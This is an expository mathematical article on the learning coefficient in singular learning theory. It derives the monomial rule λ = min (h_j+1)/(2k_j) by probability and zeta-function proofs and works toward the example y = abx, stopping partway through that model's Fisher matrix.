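# The learning coefficient of a monomial Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the example y = abx

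## What does the learning coefficient measure?

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures the complexity of a Bayesian statistical model. It belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and colleagues have built since the end of the 1990s with tools from algebraic geometry. In classical statistics, a model with d adjustable parameters has complexity d/2. This works for linear regression, where each parameter has its own separate effect on the predictions. But in neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models, many settings of the parameters give the same predictions, so d/2 is no longer the right measure and λ replaces it.

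λ is usually hard to compute. But when the function that measures the model's distance from the truth is a product of powers of the parameters, a short formula gives λ from the exponents. For example, the model y = abx predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by two parameters, a and b. When the true output is pure noise around zero, this model has λ = 1/2, whereas an ordinary two-parameter model has λ = 1. The definition of λ, which explains this difference, concerns the prior probability of parameters that are nearly right.

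### Distance from the truth

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y|x,w) for an output y given an input x. Each value of the parameter vector w = (w₁, …, w_d) specifies one distribution in the family, and w ranges over a closed, bounded region of d-dimensional space. A Bayesian adds a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. The inputs are drawn from a distribution q(x), and the outputs from a true distribution q(y|x). The learning coefficient depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call the model-truth-prior triplet in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

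The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model is the average, over inputs and true outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

K(w) = E[ log( q(y|x) / p(y|x,w) ) ].

As a function of w, this divergence is the Kullback-Leibler potential K(w). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model equals the truth. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the true set. We assume throughout that this set is not empty.

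For regression with Gaussian noise, K has a familiar form. Suppose that the model is y = f(x,w) plus noise of variance σ², and that the truth is y = f₀(x) plus noise ξ of the same variance. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the log ratio inside K equals

[ (y − f)² − (y − f₀)² ] / 2σ².

Putting y = f₀ + ξ turns the numerator into (f₀ − f)² + 2ξ(f₀ − f). The noise has mean zero whatever the input, so the second term averages to nothing, and

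K(w) = E[ (f(x,w) − f₀(x))² ] / 2σ².

The potential K is the mean squared difference between model and truth, divided by twice the noise variance. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) derives the same expression for polynomial networks observed in Gaussian noise. In all the examples below, the noise variance is 1/2 (which makes the divisor 1), the inputs are scaled so that E[x²] = 1, and each parameter has a uniform prior on [−1, 1]. If the true function is zero, then K = w² for the model y = wx, and K = a²b² for y = abx.

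### Regular and singular models

How K behaves near a true parameter depends on how strongly the model responds to small changes in w. The Fisher information matrix records this response. Its entries are

Iᵢⱼ(w) = E[ ∂ᵢ log p(y|x,w) · ∂ⱼ log p(y|x,w) ],

where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th parameter and the average runs over inputs and over outputs from the model at w. In Gaussian regression this simplifies to E[∂ᵢf · ∂ⱼf]/σ². The matrix fails to be invertible when the parameters can move in some direction without changing f to first order, for essentially every input.

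At a true parameter w₀ the Fisher matrix is also the matrix of second derivatives of K. To check this, differentiate −log p twice. One gets the product of first derivatives that appears in the Fisher matrix, minus the term ∂ᵢ∂ⱼp/p. At w₀ the model density and the true density coincide, so the average of that last term is the integral of ∂ᵢ∂ⱼp, and this is zero because a probability density integrates to 1 at every w. Near w₀, therefore,

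K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − w₀).

A model is regular when it has a single true parameter, which lies in the interior of the parameter space, and the Fisher matrix there is invertible. The straight line y = a + bx is an example if the inputs have mean zero and the true function is again zero. Expanding the square gives K = a² + b², so the only true parameter is (0, 0), where the Fisher matrix is twice the identity.

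The model y = abx is not regular, since every pair (a, b) with a = 0 or b = 0 gives the true function. A model can also fail to be regular when it has only one true parameter. An example is y = w³x with true function zero. Different values of w give different lines, so only w = 0 fits. But the Fisher information is 18w⁴, which vanishes at w = 0, and K = w⁶ is flatter there than any quadratic.

Papers define "regular" and "singular" differently. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if distinct parameters always give distinct distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, so regularity is a property of the model alone. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, applies the word to a truth and a model together. In that usage, y = w³x is singular for the true function zero and regular for the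 true function x/8, where w₀ = 1/2 and the Fisher information is 9/8. Watanabe also treats the regular theory as a special case of the singular one, so theorems about singular models hold for regular models too. Under this convention, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) follows, a model that is not regular is called "strictly singular". From here on, "singular" means "not regular" for a given truth.

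### The volume of nearly true parameters

Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is at most ε:

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw, over all w with K(w) ≤ ε.

This is the share of the prior that lies within a tolerance ε of the truth. As ε shrinks, V(ε) normally goes to zero, since a point has no length and a curve has no area. What distinguishes one model from another is the rate. If K is analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point) and the prior is smooth and positive, then for small ε

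V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Here C is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, obtains this law from a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka on the resolution of singularities, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses it as the definition of the pair.

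In the regular case no such theorem is necessary. K is continuous on a closed, bounded region and has no zero except w₀, so for small ε every parameter with K(w) ≤ ε lies close to w₀, where the quadratic approximation holds. Change coordinates to u = (I(w₀)/2)^(1/2) (w − w₀). In these coordinates K is approximately |u|², and the condition K ≤ ε describes a ball of radius √ε. A ball of that radius in d dimensions has volume c_d ε^(d/2), where c_d is the volume of the unit ball. Returning to w divides the volume by the square root of det(I(w₀)/2), and over so small a region the prior is nearly constant. Hence

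V(ε) ≈ φ(w₀) c_d ε^(d/2) / √det(I(w₀)/2).

The exponent is d/2 and there is no logarithm, so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

For the straight line, V(ε) can be calculated exactly. The set where a² + b² ≤ ε is a disc of area πε, and the uniform prior on a square of side 2 has density 1/4, so V(ε) = πε/4 for ε ≤ 1. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1 for this two-parameter model.

The learning coefficient λ is the power of ε with which the volume V(ε) shrinks. The Fisher matrix affects only the constant in front of that power. Replacing y = wx by y = 10wx makes K a hundred times steeper and cuts V(ε) from √ε to √ε/10, but both models have λ = 1/2.

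That power strongly affects how much of the prior is close to the truth. In y = w³x, the condition w⁶ ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/6), so V(ε) = ε^(1/6) and λ = 1/6. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the prior for y = w³x is close enough to the truth, compared with a thousandth for y = wx and less than a millionth for the straight line.

Lau and colleagues describe this in terms of information. Singling out the region K ≤ ε takes −log₂ V(ε) bits. When m = 1, halving an already small ε takes about λ more bits, which is one bit for the straight line, half a bit for y = wx and a sixth of a bit for y = w³x.

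*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines λ as the limit of ε · d/dε log V(ε) as ε → 0, which is the limiting slope of log V plotted against log ε. A logarithmic factor in V(ε) does not change this limit, but it makes the slope converge slowly. If V(ε) is exactly C ε^λ log(1/ε), the slope is λ − 1/log(1/ε), which is still 0.07 below λ at ε = 10⁻⁶.

### Two equivalent definitions

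Many papers introduce λ and m by other routes. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, starts from the zeta function of the learning problem,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when z has positive real part, and the function it defines extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles. The largest pole is at −λ, and its order is m. The remaining definition uses the integral

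Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

which for large n decays like a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). This one is closest to statistical practice. If n is the number of observations and a sample average replaces K, the integral becomes, up to a factor that does not involve the model, the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that the integrals give the same λ and m. They are connected through the density v(t) = V′(t), which describes how the prior is distributed over the values t of K. The zeta function is the integral of t^z v(t), and Z(n) is the integral of e^(−nt) v(t), so the behaviour of v near t = 0 determines λ and m for both.

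For the straight line, v(t) = π/4 for t between 0 and 1, which contributes π/(4(z + 1)) to the zeta function. The corners of the square, where K exceeds 1, contribute a finite amount for every z, so the largest pole is at −1 and has order 1. The exponential integral is π/(4n), up to an exponentially small correction. Both calculations give λ = 1 and m = 1.

### Half an effective number of parameters

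In a regular model, 2λ is the number of parameters, d. If instead K = w₁² + … + w_r², so that K does not depend on the other d − r parameters, the nearly true region is the product of an r-dimensional ball of radius √ε and the full range of those other parameters. Its volume is proportional to ε^(r/2), so 2λ = r, the number of parameters that affect K. This is why λ is often read as half an effective number of parameters. Watanabe's theorems support this reading, because λ replaces d/2 both in the large-sample formula for the free energy (minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood) and in the formula for the average prediction error.

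The rank of the Fisher matrix is easier to compute, and it gives the correct effective number of parameters when the extra ones are idle. It fails for y = w³x, where the rank at the true parameter is zero although the model depends on w. Carroll raises this objection in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the subject, and proposes the volume exponent as a better notion of dimension. For y = w³x it gives 2λ = 1/3, which means that the volume shrinks as it would in a regular model with a third of a parameter, if such a model existed.

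λ measures how thinly a particular parametrization and prior cover the neighbourhood of a particular true function, with a smaller λ meaning more prior probability nearby. Calling it "complexity" can therefore mislead, because two models with the same set of functions can have different λ. The models y = w³x and y = ux, with w and u both between −1 and 1, contain exactly the same lines, yet when the true function is zero the first has λ = 1/6 and the second has λ = 1/2. A uniform prior on w gives the slope u = w³ the density |u|^(−2/3)/6, which is infinite at u = 0, so the first model puts much more prior probability near the flat line than the second does with a uniform prior on u.

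This does not contradict the proof by Lau and colleagues that λ stays the same under a change of coordinates. Their result requires a smooth change with a smooth inverse, which stretches volumes by at most a bounded factor, and the prior must be transformed along with the coordinates. Replacing w by w³ is not such a change, because its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. Giving the new coordinate a new uniform prior alters the problem further.

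The learning coefficient λ also depends on the true function. For the model y = w³x, λ is 1/6 when the true function is zero and 1/2 when it is x/8, because the model is regular in the second case. A regular model has λ = d/2 for every true function at which it stays regular. For a singular model, a statement such as "the learning coefficient is 1/2" is incomplete unless the distribution of the data is also specified.

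### The real log canonical threshold

Algebraic geometers call the same exponent the real log canonical threshold and study it without reference to data. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) defines it for an analytic function f and a positive weight φ on a compact region, again through the poles of a zeta function, and obtains the learning coefficient by setting f = K. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, define it for a function alone and call it "a purely algebraic quantity".

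The learning coefficient of a statistical problem is the threshold of the function and weight that the problem produces. Quite different problems can have the same threshold. For example, regression on two uncorrelated inputs, y = ax₁ + bx₂, gives the same K = a² + b² as the straight line with an intercept, and therefore the same λ.

If the prior is positive everywhere on the true set, it has no effect on the exponent, and the learning coefficient equals the threshold of K. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) states this condition. The two values can differ if the prior vanishes on the true set. For example, if K = w² and the prior density is |w| on [−1, 1], which is zero at the true parameter, then V(ε) = ε and the learning coefficient is 1, although the threshold of w² is 1/2.

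The threshold can also be computed in a small neighbourhood of any point of the true set. The result is called the local learning coefficient in statistics. The global λ is the smallest of these local values, so the value at any true parameter is an upper bound on λ.

Published values do not all use the same scale. Lin and Graziani attach thresholds to lists of functions f₁, …, f_r whose squares sum to K, and they put the exponent −z/2 on that sum, so their threshold is 2λ. For example, the function a² + b² and the list (a, b) describe the same straight-line regression with λ = 1, but the function has threshold 1 and the list has threshold 2.

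## Why is the learning coefficient of a monomial the smallest (h_j+1)/(2k_j)?

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is small whenever one of its factors is small. If K is such a product, for example w₁²w₂⁴ on the unit square, then K is small wherever either coordinate is close enough to zero. Each coordinate w_j therefore gives a strip of nearly true parameters, and the prior probability of that strip shrinks as ε to the power (h_j+1)/(2k_j). The probability with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly, and that exponent is λ.

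### Normal crossing form

The rule applies when both K and the weight are products of powers, apart from factors that never vanish:

K(w) = a(w) · w₁^(2k₁) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d),

weight = b(w) · |w₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |w_d|^(h_d).

Here a and b are continuous and positive on the whole region, boundary included. The exponents k_j and h_j are whole numbers, zero or larger, and at least one k_j is positive. The weight is the density used to measure volume: the prior, multiplied by a Jacobian determinant if the coordinates w are not the original parameters. For now the region is a box, either [0, 1]^d or [−1, 1]^d. Under these conditions

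λ = the smallest (h_j+1)/(2k_j) among the coordinates with k_j > 0,

m = the number of coordinates that attain this smallest value.

The name "normal crossing" describes the true set, which consists of pieces of the coordinate planes w_j = 0, so its crossings are no more complicated than those of the axes. Algebraic geometers have a matching notion, the simple normal crossing divisor, a collection of smooth surfaces that meet as coordinate planes do. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (2024) relates the two notions.

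Some texts, including Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), omit the factor a(w). This loses no generality near any given true parameter. Suppose w₁ is zero there and k₁ is positive. Then u₁ = w₁ · a(w)^(1/(2k₁)) can replace w₁ as a coordinate, and K becomes a pure product of powers.

Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, carry this out for a small neural network, y = w₁ tanh(w₂x), with noise of variance 1, inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a true function of zero. The potential is

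K = w₁²w₂² · K₀(w₂)/2, where K₀(t) = ∫₀¹ tanh²(tx)/t² dx.

The factor K₀(w₂)/2 falls from 1/6 at w₂ = 0 to about 0.12 at w₂ = 1, so it is never zero. Replacing w₂ with w₂ · √(K₀(w₂)/2) turns K into the square of a product of two coordinates, the same form it has for y = abx.

### Why the powers of K are even

In Gaussian regression the even powers come from squaring. K is the mean of (f − f₀)² divided by 2σ², so if the difference between model and truth has a monomial factor,

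f(x,w) − f₀(x) = w₁^(k₁) ⋯ w_d^(k_d) · g(x,w),

then K contains the square of that factor. What remains is a(w) = E[g(x,w)²]/2σ², which is positive unless g is zero for essentially every input.

The same thing happens in other models, although K is then the average of a log ratio and no square is visible in its definition. Let r = log(q/p) be the log ratio. Because p is a probability density, E[e^(−r)] = ∫ p = 1, and therefore

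K = E[r] = E[e^(−r) − 1 + r].

For small r, the expression in the last bracket is approximately r²/2, so a monomial factor of r appears squared in K. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) states this as a lemma and uses it to get the exponents of K from those of the log ratio.

The step E[e^(−r)] = 1 can fail if the model gives positive probability to outcomes that never occur under the truth. For example, if the model is a coin that lands heads with probability w between 0 and 1, and the true coin always lands tails, then K(w) = log(1/(1 − w)). This is close to w for small w, so its leading power is odd. *Useful Facts about RLCT* (Lin, 2012) gives a separate formula for discrete models in which some true probabilities are zero, and lists equal supports among the conditions of Watanabe's theorem on the marginal likelihood. The volume calculation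 does not depend on that step. With a uniform prior, V(ε) = 1 − e^(−ε), so λ = 1, which the rule also gives when 1 replaces 2k.

### Where h_j comes from

If the prior is positive everywhere and the coordinates are the original parameters, every h_j is zero. A positive h_j can come from a prior that vanishes along w_j = 0. The earlier example of K = w² with prior density |w| has k = 1 and h = 1, so the rule gives (1+1)/2 = 1, matching the direct calculation.

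The other source is a change of coordinates. In the earlier models y = ux and y = w³x, where the true function is zero, substituting u = w³ turns K = u² into w⁶. Since du = 3w² dw, a uniform prior on u becomes a prior on w proportional to w². The rule with k = 3 and h = 2 then gives λ = (2+1)/6 = 1/2, the same as before the substitution. A uniform prior on w has no such factor, so h = 0 and λ = 1/6.

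This calculation also explains why the rule uses h_j + 1 rather than h_j. Under the substitution u = w^r, the weight u^h du becomes r · w^(r(h+1)−1) dw. The substitution multiplies both h + 1 and 2k by r, so their ratio stays the same.

In several dimensions, making K a monomial can require a change of coordinates, such as a blow-up, which introduces a Jacobian factor. Lin includes such factors in the weight from the start by allowing densities |φ|, where φ is the product of an analytic function, which may have zeros, and a smooth positive function.

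The h_j are defined only if any zeros of the prior also lie along coordinate planes. For this reason, *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) uses coordinates in which K has normal crossing form, and so do the vanishing factor of the prior and the functions that define the boundary of the parameter space.

### Why bounded factors make no difference

The factors a(w) and b(w) do not appear in the formula for λ because they can change V(ε) only by a bounded factor. Both are continuous and positive on a closed, bounded region, so each has a positive minimum and a finite maximum.

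Consider a(w) first. Let K₀ be the monomial without it, and suppose that c₁K₀ ≤ K ≤ c₂K₀ for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Every parameter with K₀ ≤ ε/c₂ has K ≤ ε, and every parameter with K ≤ ε has K₀ ≤ ε/c₁. Writing V₀ for the volume function of K₀,

V₀(ε/c₂) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₀(ε/c₁).

If V₀(ε) behaves like C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), dividing ε by a constant c multiplies V₀(ε) by a factor that tends to c^(−λ), because the ratio of log(c/ε) to log(1/ε) tends to 1. So V(ε) lies between two constant multiples of ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), which determines both λ and m. If the weight b(w) lies between b₁ and b₂, including it multiplies the volume by a factor between b₁ and b₂.

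This comparison principle is useful beyond monomials because it lets us replace an awkward K with any simpler function within constant factors of it. Lin also proves a one-sided version, which states that if K ≥ cK₀ for a positive constant c, then the λ of K is at least that of K₀.

Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026) rely on the principle throughout *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*. They study a model of test results in which the log odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), where a is the item's discrimination, b its difficulty and θ the respondent's ability. Take one item and one respondent, fix θ at 0, and let the true probability of a correct answer be 1/2. The potential is then log cosh(ab/2). This is not a polynomial, but its ratio to a²b² stays between 0.120 and 0.125 for a and b between −1 and 1, so replacing it with a²b² does not change λ or m.

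The proof of the rule can therefore begin with the simpler case where a(w) and b(w) are 1. The coordinate planes cut the box [−1, 1]^d into 2^d smaller boxes that are mirror images of one another, so it is enough to treat [0, 1]^d. We also multiply the weight by (h₁+1) ⋯ (h_d+1) to make it a probability density.

### The power of ε for one coordinate

With a single coordinate, w^(2k) ≤ ε means w ≤ ε^(1/(2k)). The density (h+1)w^h puts probability s^(h+1) on the interval from 0 to s. Hence

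V(ε) = ε^((h+1)/(2k)),

with no approximation. Raising k makes K flatter near zero and widens the interval of nearly true parameters. Raising h removes prior probability from that interval. The exponent weighs one effect against the other.

With several coordinates, it is easy to show that λ is at most the smallest (h_j+1)/(2k_j). Every factor w_j^(2k_j) is at most 1, so if any one of them is at most ε, the product is too. V(ε) is therefore at least ε^((h_j+1)/(2k_j)) for every j with k_j > 0, which gives the upper bound on λ. To show that λ is no smaller, we also need to check the parameters where the product is at most ε but every individual factor is above ε. These add some volume, but not enough to lower the exponent. If two or more coordinates tie for the smallest exponent, the added volume contributes a logarithmic factor to V(ε).

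### A proof by waiting times

Bhattacharya and colleagues aim to derive the rule using only elementary probability. They draw w at random from the weight and take the logarithm of K, which turns the product into a sum.

The weight is a product of functions of single coordinates, so the w_j are independent. Write λ_j for (h_j+1)/(2k_j), and for each coordinate with k_j > 0 define

Z_j = −log(w_j^(2k_j)) = −2k_j log w_j.

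This is a positive random variable, and it is large when w_j is close to zero. For any z ≥ 0, Z_j exceeds z exactly when w_j is below e^(−z/(2k_j)), and the probability of that is

(e^(−z/(2k_j)))^(h_j+1) = e^(−λ_j z).

So Z_j has an exponential distribution with rate λ_j, the standard model for the waiting time until an event that happens at a constant rate. The sum Z of the Z_j is −log K, and K ≤ ε means that Z is at least log(1/ε). Therefore

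V(ε) = the probability that Z is at least log(1/ε).

The volume of nearly true parameters is now the tail probability of a sum of independent waiting times. A coordinate with k_j = 0 does not appear in K, so it contributes nothing to the sum.

Suppose first that all the rates equal λ and that there are m of them. Waiting for m events in succession takes longer than a time s exactly when fewer than m events have happened by time s. The number of events by then has a Poisson distribution with mean λs, so the probability is

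e^(−λs) · [1 + λs + (λs)²/2! + … + (λs)^(m−1)/(m−1)!].

Substituting s = log(1/ε) turns e^(−λs) into ε^λ and the last term in the bracket into a multiple of (log 1/ε)^(m−1). This gives the rule when (h_j+1)/(2k_j) is the same for every coordinate.

If the rates differ, let λ be the smallest and suppose that m coordinates share it. Let W be the sum of the waiting times for these m coordinates and R the sum of all the others, whose rates are larger than λ. If R takes the value r, then W has only to exceed s − r. For large s, this is more likely than exceeding s by a factor that approaches e^(λr), and the factor is never greater than e^(λr). Averaging over R gives

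P(Z > s) ≈ P(W > s) · E[e^(λR)].

The average on the right is finite precisely because every rate in R is larger than λ. It equals the product of λ_j/(λ_j − λ) over the coordinates that do not tie for the minimum. (The bound e^(λr) is what justifies taking the limit inside the average.) So the other coordinates affect only the constant, and the result is

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), with C = λ^(m−1)/(m−1)! · ∏ λ_j/(λ_j − λ),

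where the product again runs over the coordinates with λ_j > λ and k_j > 0. This completes the proof of the rule.

Bhattacharya and colleagues use a different last step. They bound the sum stochastically from below and above by simpler sums, and conclude that the exponential integral Z(n) lies between two constant multiples of n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Their theorem assumes every h_j is positive, but the argument also works when h_j = 0, as in their own examples.

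The proof also shows where the nearly true parameters are. When all the coordinates tie and Z has a given value, every way of dividing that value among the Z_j is equally likely. With two tied coordinates, K can be about 10⁻⁸ because one factor is 10⁻⁸ and the other is near 1, because both are near 10⁻⁴, or because of anything in between. The logarithm in V(ε) measures the range of possible divisions, which grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

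When only one coordinate has the smallest (h_j+1)/(2k_j), K is small almost entirely because that coordinate is close to zero, and the other coordinates are not unusually small.

### The example w₁²w₂⁴

For K = w₁²w₂⁴ on the unit square with uniform weight, k = (1, 2) and h = (0, 0). The candidates for λ are 1/2 from w₁ and 1/4 from w₂, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The constant is (1/2)/(1/2 − 1/4) = 2, so the proof gives V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4).

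It is easy to check this by direct integration. For a given w₂, the condition K ≤ ε is w₁ ≤ √ε/w₂². If w₂ is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ in [0, 1] satisfies it, which gives a full strip of area ε^(1/4). Above the strip, the allowed length is √ε/w₂², and integrating this from ε^(1/4) to 1 gives ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). In total

V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2).

The strip contributes half of the leading term, and the region just above it contributes the other half. The coordinate w₁ doubles the constant but doesn't change the exponent. Among the nearly true parameters, the probability that w₁ is below x approaches √x as ε shrinks, so the median of w₁ approaches 1/4. The coordinate w₂ is typically much smaller, of order ε^(1/4).

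Now change the weight to 2w₂, which vanishes along the line w₂ = 0. This raises h₂ to 1, and the candidate for w₂ goes up from 1/4 to (1+1)/4 = 1/2. The two coordinates tie, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The formula for equal rates gives the exact volume:

V(ε) = ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

At ε = 10⁻⁴ the uniform weight puts 19 per cent of its probability on nearly true parameters, and the weight 2w₂ puts 5.6 per cent there. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the figures are 2.0 and 0.10 per cent.

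Intermediate weights show how the logarithm comes about. Let the weight be proportional to w₂^h, with h any number between 0 and 1; the probability argument does not require whole numbers. The candidate for w₂ is (h+1)/4, still below 1/2, so m = 1. But the constant in front of ε^λ is 2/(1 − h), which grows without limit as h approaches 1. Written out,

V(ε) = [2ε^((h+1)/4) − (1+h)ε^(1/2)] / (1 − h).

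As h tends to 1, the numerator and denominator both tend to zero, and their ratio tends to the formula with the logarithm. So near a tie, the pure power law is accurate only at very small ε, because at larger ε two terms of opposite sign are almost equal in size.

### A proof with the zeta function

Most papers on singular learning theory prove the rule using the zeta function, the integral of K^z against the weight. Hayashi (2021), in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduces the method with one coordinate and K = w². The integral of w^(2z) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2z+1) when z has positive real part. This formula is defined for every complex z except −1/2, where it has a pole, so λ = 1/2.

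For a monomial in several coordinates on [0, 1]^d, with a(w) = b(w) = 1, the integral splits into a product of one-dimensional integrals:

ζ(z) = 1/(2k₁z + h₁ + 1) · … · 1/(2k_d z + h_d + 1).

The factor for w_j has a pole at z = −(h_j+1)/(2k_j). The largest pole of the product is the one closest to zero, so λ is the smallest of the ratios. If m factors have a pole at that same point, the product has a pole of order m there. A coordinate with k_j = 0 supplies only the constant 1/(h_j+1), which has no pole. (In Hayashi's printed version the denominators lack the +1, evidently a misprint, since the formula for λ that follows has it.)

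For w₁²w₂⁴ with uniform weight,

ζ(z) = 1/((2z+1)(4z+1)) = 2/(4z+1) − 1/(2z+1),

with its largest pole at −1/4. The weight 2w₂ changes this to 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. One can even recover V(ε) from the partial fractions. A volume function ε^μ has density μt^(μ−1), whose zeta function is μ/(z+μ). So 2/(4z+1) corresponds to 2ε^(1/4) and 1/(2z+1) to ε^(1/2), and their difference is the volume found by direct integration.

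This proof is closely related to the one by waiting times. Since K = e^(−Z), the zeta function is the average of e^(−zZ), which is the Laplace transform of Z. The Laplace transform of a sum of independent variables is the product of their transforms, and an exponential variable of rate λ_j has transform λ_j/(z+λ_j). The poles of the zeta function are therefore at −λ_j, the negatives of the waiting times' rates.

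The probability argument needs no complex analysis and gives the constant C directly, but non-constant factors are easier to handle with the zeta function.

Lin states the result in that generality. Let f = w₁^(κ₁) ⋯ w_d^(κ_d), and let the weight be w₁^(τ₁) ⋯ w_d^(τ_d) times a smooth function φ that is positive at the origin and vanishes outside a bounded region. Over the set where all coordinates are nonnegative, the threshold of f is the smallest (τ_j+1)/κ_j, and its multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. The proof replaces φ by a Taylor polynomial plus a remainder. Powers of w_j in the polynomial increase τ_j, which can only move poles further from zero, so no term produces a pole closer to zero than the constant term φ(0) does.

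### Products and sums

The one-coordinate result extends to factors that depend on several parameters. If K is the product of K₁ and K₂, which depend on separate sets of parameters with independent priors, then its zeta function is the product of theirs. As Lin records, the λ of K is the smaller of the two factors' values, and if those values are equal, the multiplicities add. Applying this one coordinate at a time also gives the rule for monomials.

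Unlike a monomial, a sum K = K₁ + K₂ is small only when both terms are small, and the values of λ add. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, three times the value for w₁²w₂⁴. The regular value d/2 comes from a sum of d squares, each contributing 1/2.

With a positive prior and no Jacobian, all the h_j are zero and the rule shortens to

λ = 1/(2 · the largest k_j).

At least one k_j is 1 or more, so in this case λ is at most 1/2, however many parameters the monomial potential contains.

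### The shape of the region

The rule assumes that the region is a box near the relevant true parameters. Lin gives an example that shows why, and squaring his function turns it into w₁²w₂⁴. Cut the unit square along its diagonal. In the triangle where w₂ ≤ w₁, λ is still 1/4. In the triangle where w₁ ≤ w₂, the volume is

V(ε) = (3/2)ε^(1/3) − ε^(1/2),

so λ = 1/3, although K and the uniform weight are the same. The value 1/4 comes from the edge w₂ = 0, and this second triangle touches that edge only at the origin. Most of the strip that shrinks so slowly lies outside it.

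The diagonal boundary causes a problem because it is not a coordinate line. Boundaries along coordinate planes do not cause this problem, and shortening the sides of a box changes only the constant, as long as the box still includes the origin.

Sometimes a potential has normal crossing form only in patches, each with its own coordinates and exponents. The volume is then at least the largest of the patch volumes and at most their sum, so the patch with the smallest exponent determines λ. If several patches share that exponent, m is the largest multiplicity among them. Watanabe therefore writes λ as a minimum over coordinate systems as well as over coordinates.

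The same reasoning applies to the local learning coefficient at a single true parameter inside a box. Coordinates that are nonzero there contribute only nonvanishing factors, so the minimum runs only over the coordinates that are zero. For w₁²w₂⁴ with uniform weight on the square [−1, 1]², the local learning coefficient is 1/2 at (0, 1/2) and 1/4 at (1/2, 0).

### Differences in notation

Published versions of the rule differ in three ways that can change an answer by a factor of two or by a sign.

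Watanabe, Hayashi, and Bhattacharya and colleagues write the exponents of K as 2k_j. Lin writes the exponents of a general function as κ_j, so applying his formula to K requires setting κ_j = 2k_j. *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) also omits the 2 and gives the pair (1, 4) for a product of four different variables. All four exponents are 1, so the threshold is 1, and all four coordinates attain it, which gives multiplicity 4. If K were the square of that product, its learning coefficient would be 1/2, still with multiplicity 4.

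The sign of the poles depends on the sign of the exponent in the zeta function. Lin, Graziani, and Bhattacharya and colleagues integrate K^(−z) instead of K^z, so their poles are positive and λ is the smallest pole.

Coordinates with k_j = 0 also need a convention, because the ratio's denominator is zero. Watanabe counts the ratio as infinite, and Suzuki and colleagues restrict the minimum to positive k_j. The two conventions give the same λ and m.

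## What does the rule give for y = abx?

When the true function is zero, the model y = abx has learning coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2. The rule gives both numbers directly because K is already a monomial in a and b. V(ε) and the zeta function also have exact formulas for this model, so we can check the answer without the rule.

### The potential and the true set

With noise of variance 1/2 and a true function of zero, K is the mean square of the model's prediction:

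K(a,b) = E[(abx − 0)²] = a²b² E[x²] = a²b².

The true set consists of the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0. Inside the square of allowed parameters, they form a cross whose four arms run from the centre to the midpoints of the sides.

K rises more slowly from points on the cross that are closer to the centre. If we start at (a₀, 0) and change only b, then K = a₀²b², a parabola that becomes flatter as a₀ approaches 0. At the centre, K has no quadratic term in any direction. Along the diagonal a = b = t, where it rises fastest, K = t⁴.

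The input x affects K only through E[x²], so teaching material on singular learning theory often leaves x out. The model is then a normal distribution for a single number y with mean ab, and the true mean is zero. Its potential is a²b²/(2σ²), which equals a²b² when the variance σ² is 1/2. With the more usual variance of 1, the potential is a²b²/2, so the parameters within a tolerance ε are those within 2ε in our version. This changes the constant in V(ε) but not λ or m. Levine starts from a²b² as a toy loss function and gives the same values, λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

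### The Fisher matrix

The function f = abx has derivative bx with respect to a, and ax with respect to b. The formula for Gaussian regression, E[∂ᵢf · ∂ⱼf]/σ², then gives the Fisher matrix, row by row:

I(a,b) = 2 [[b², ab], [ab, a²]].

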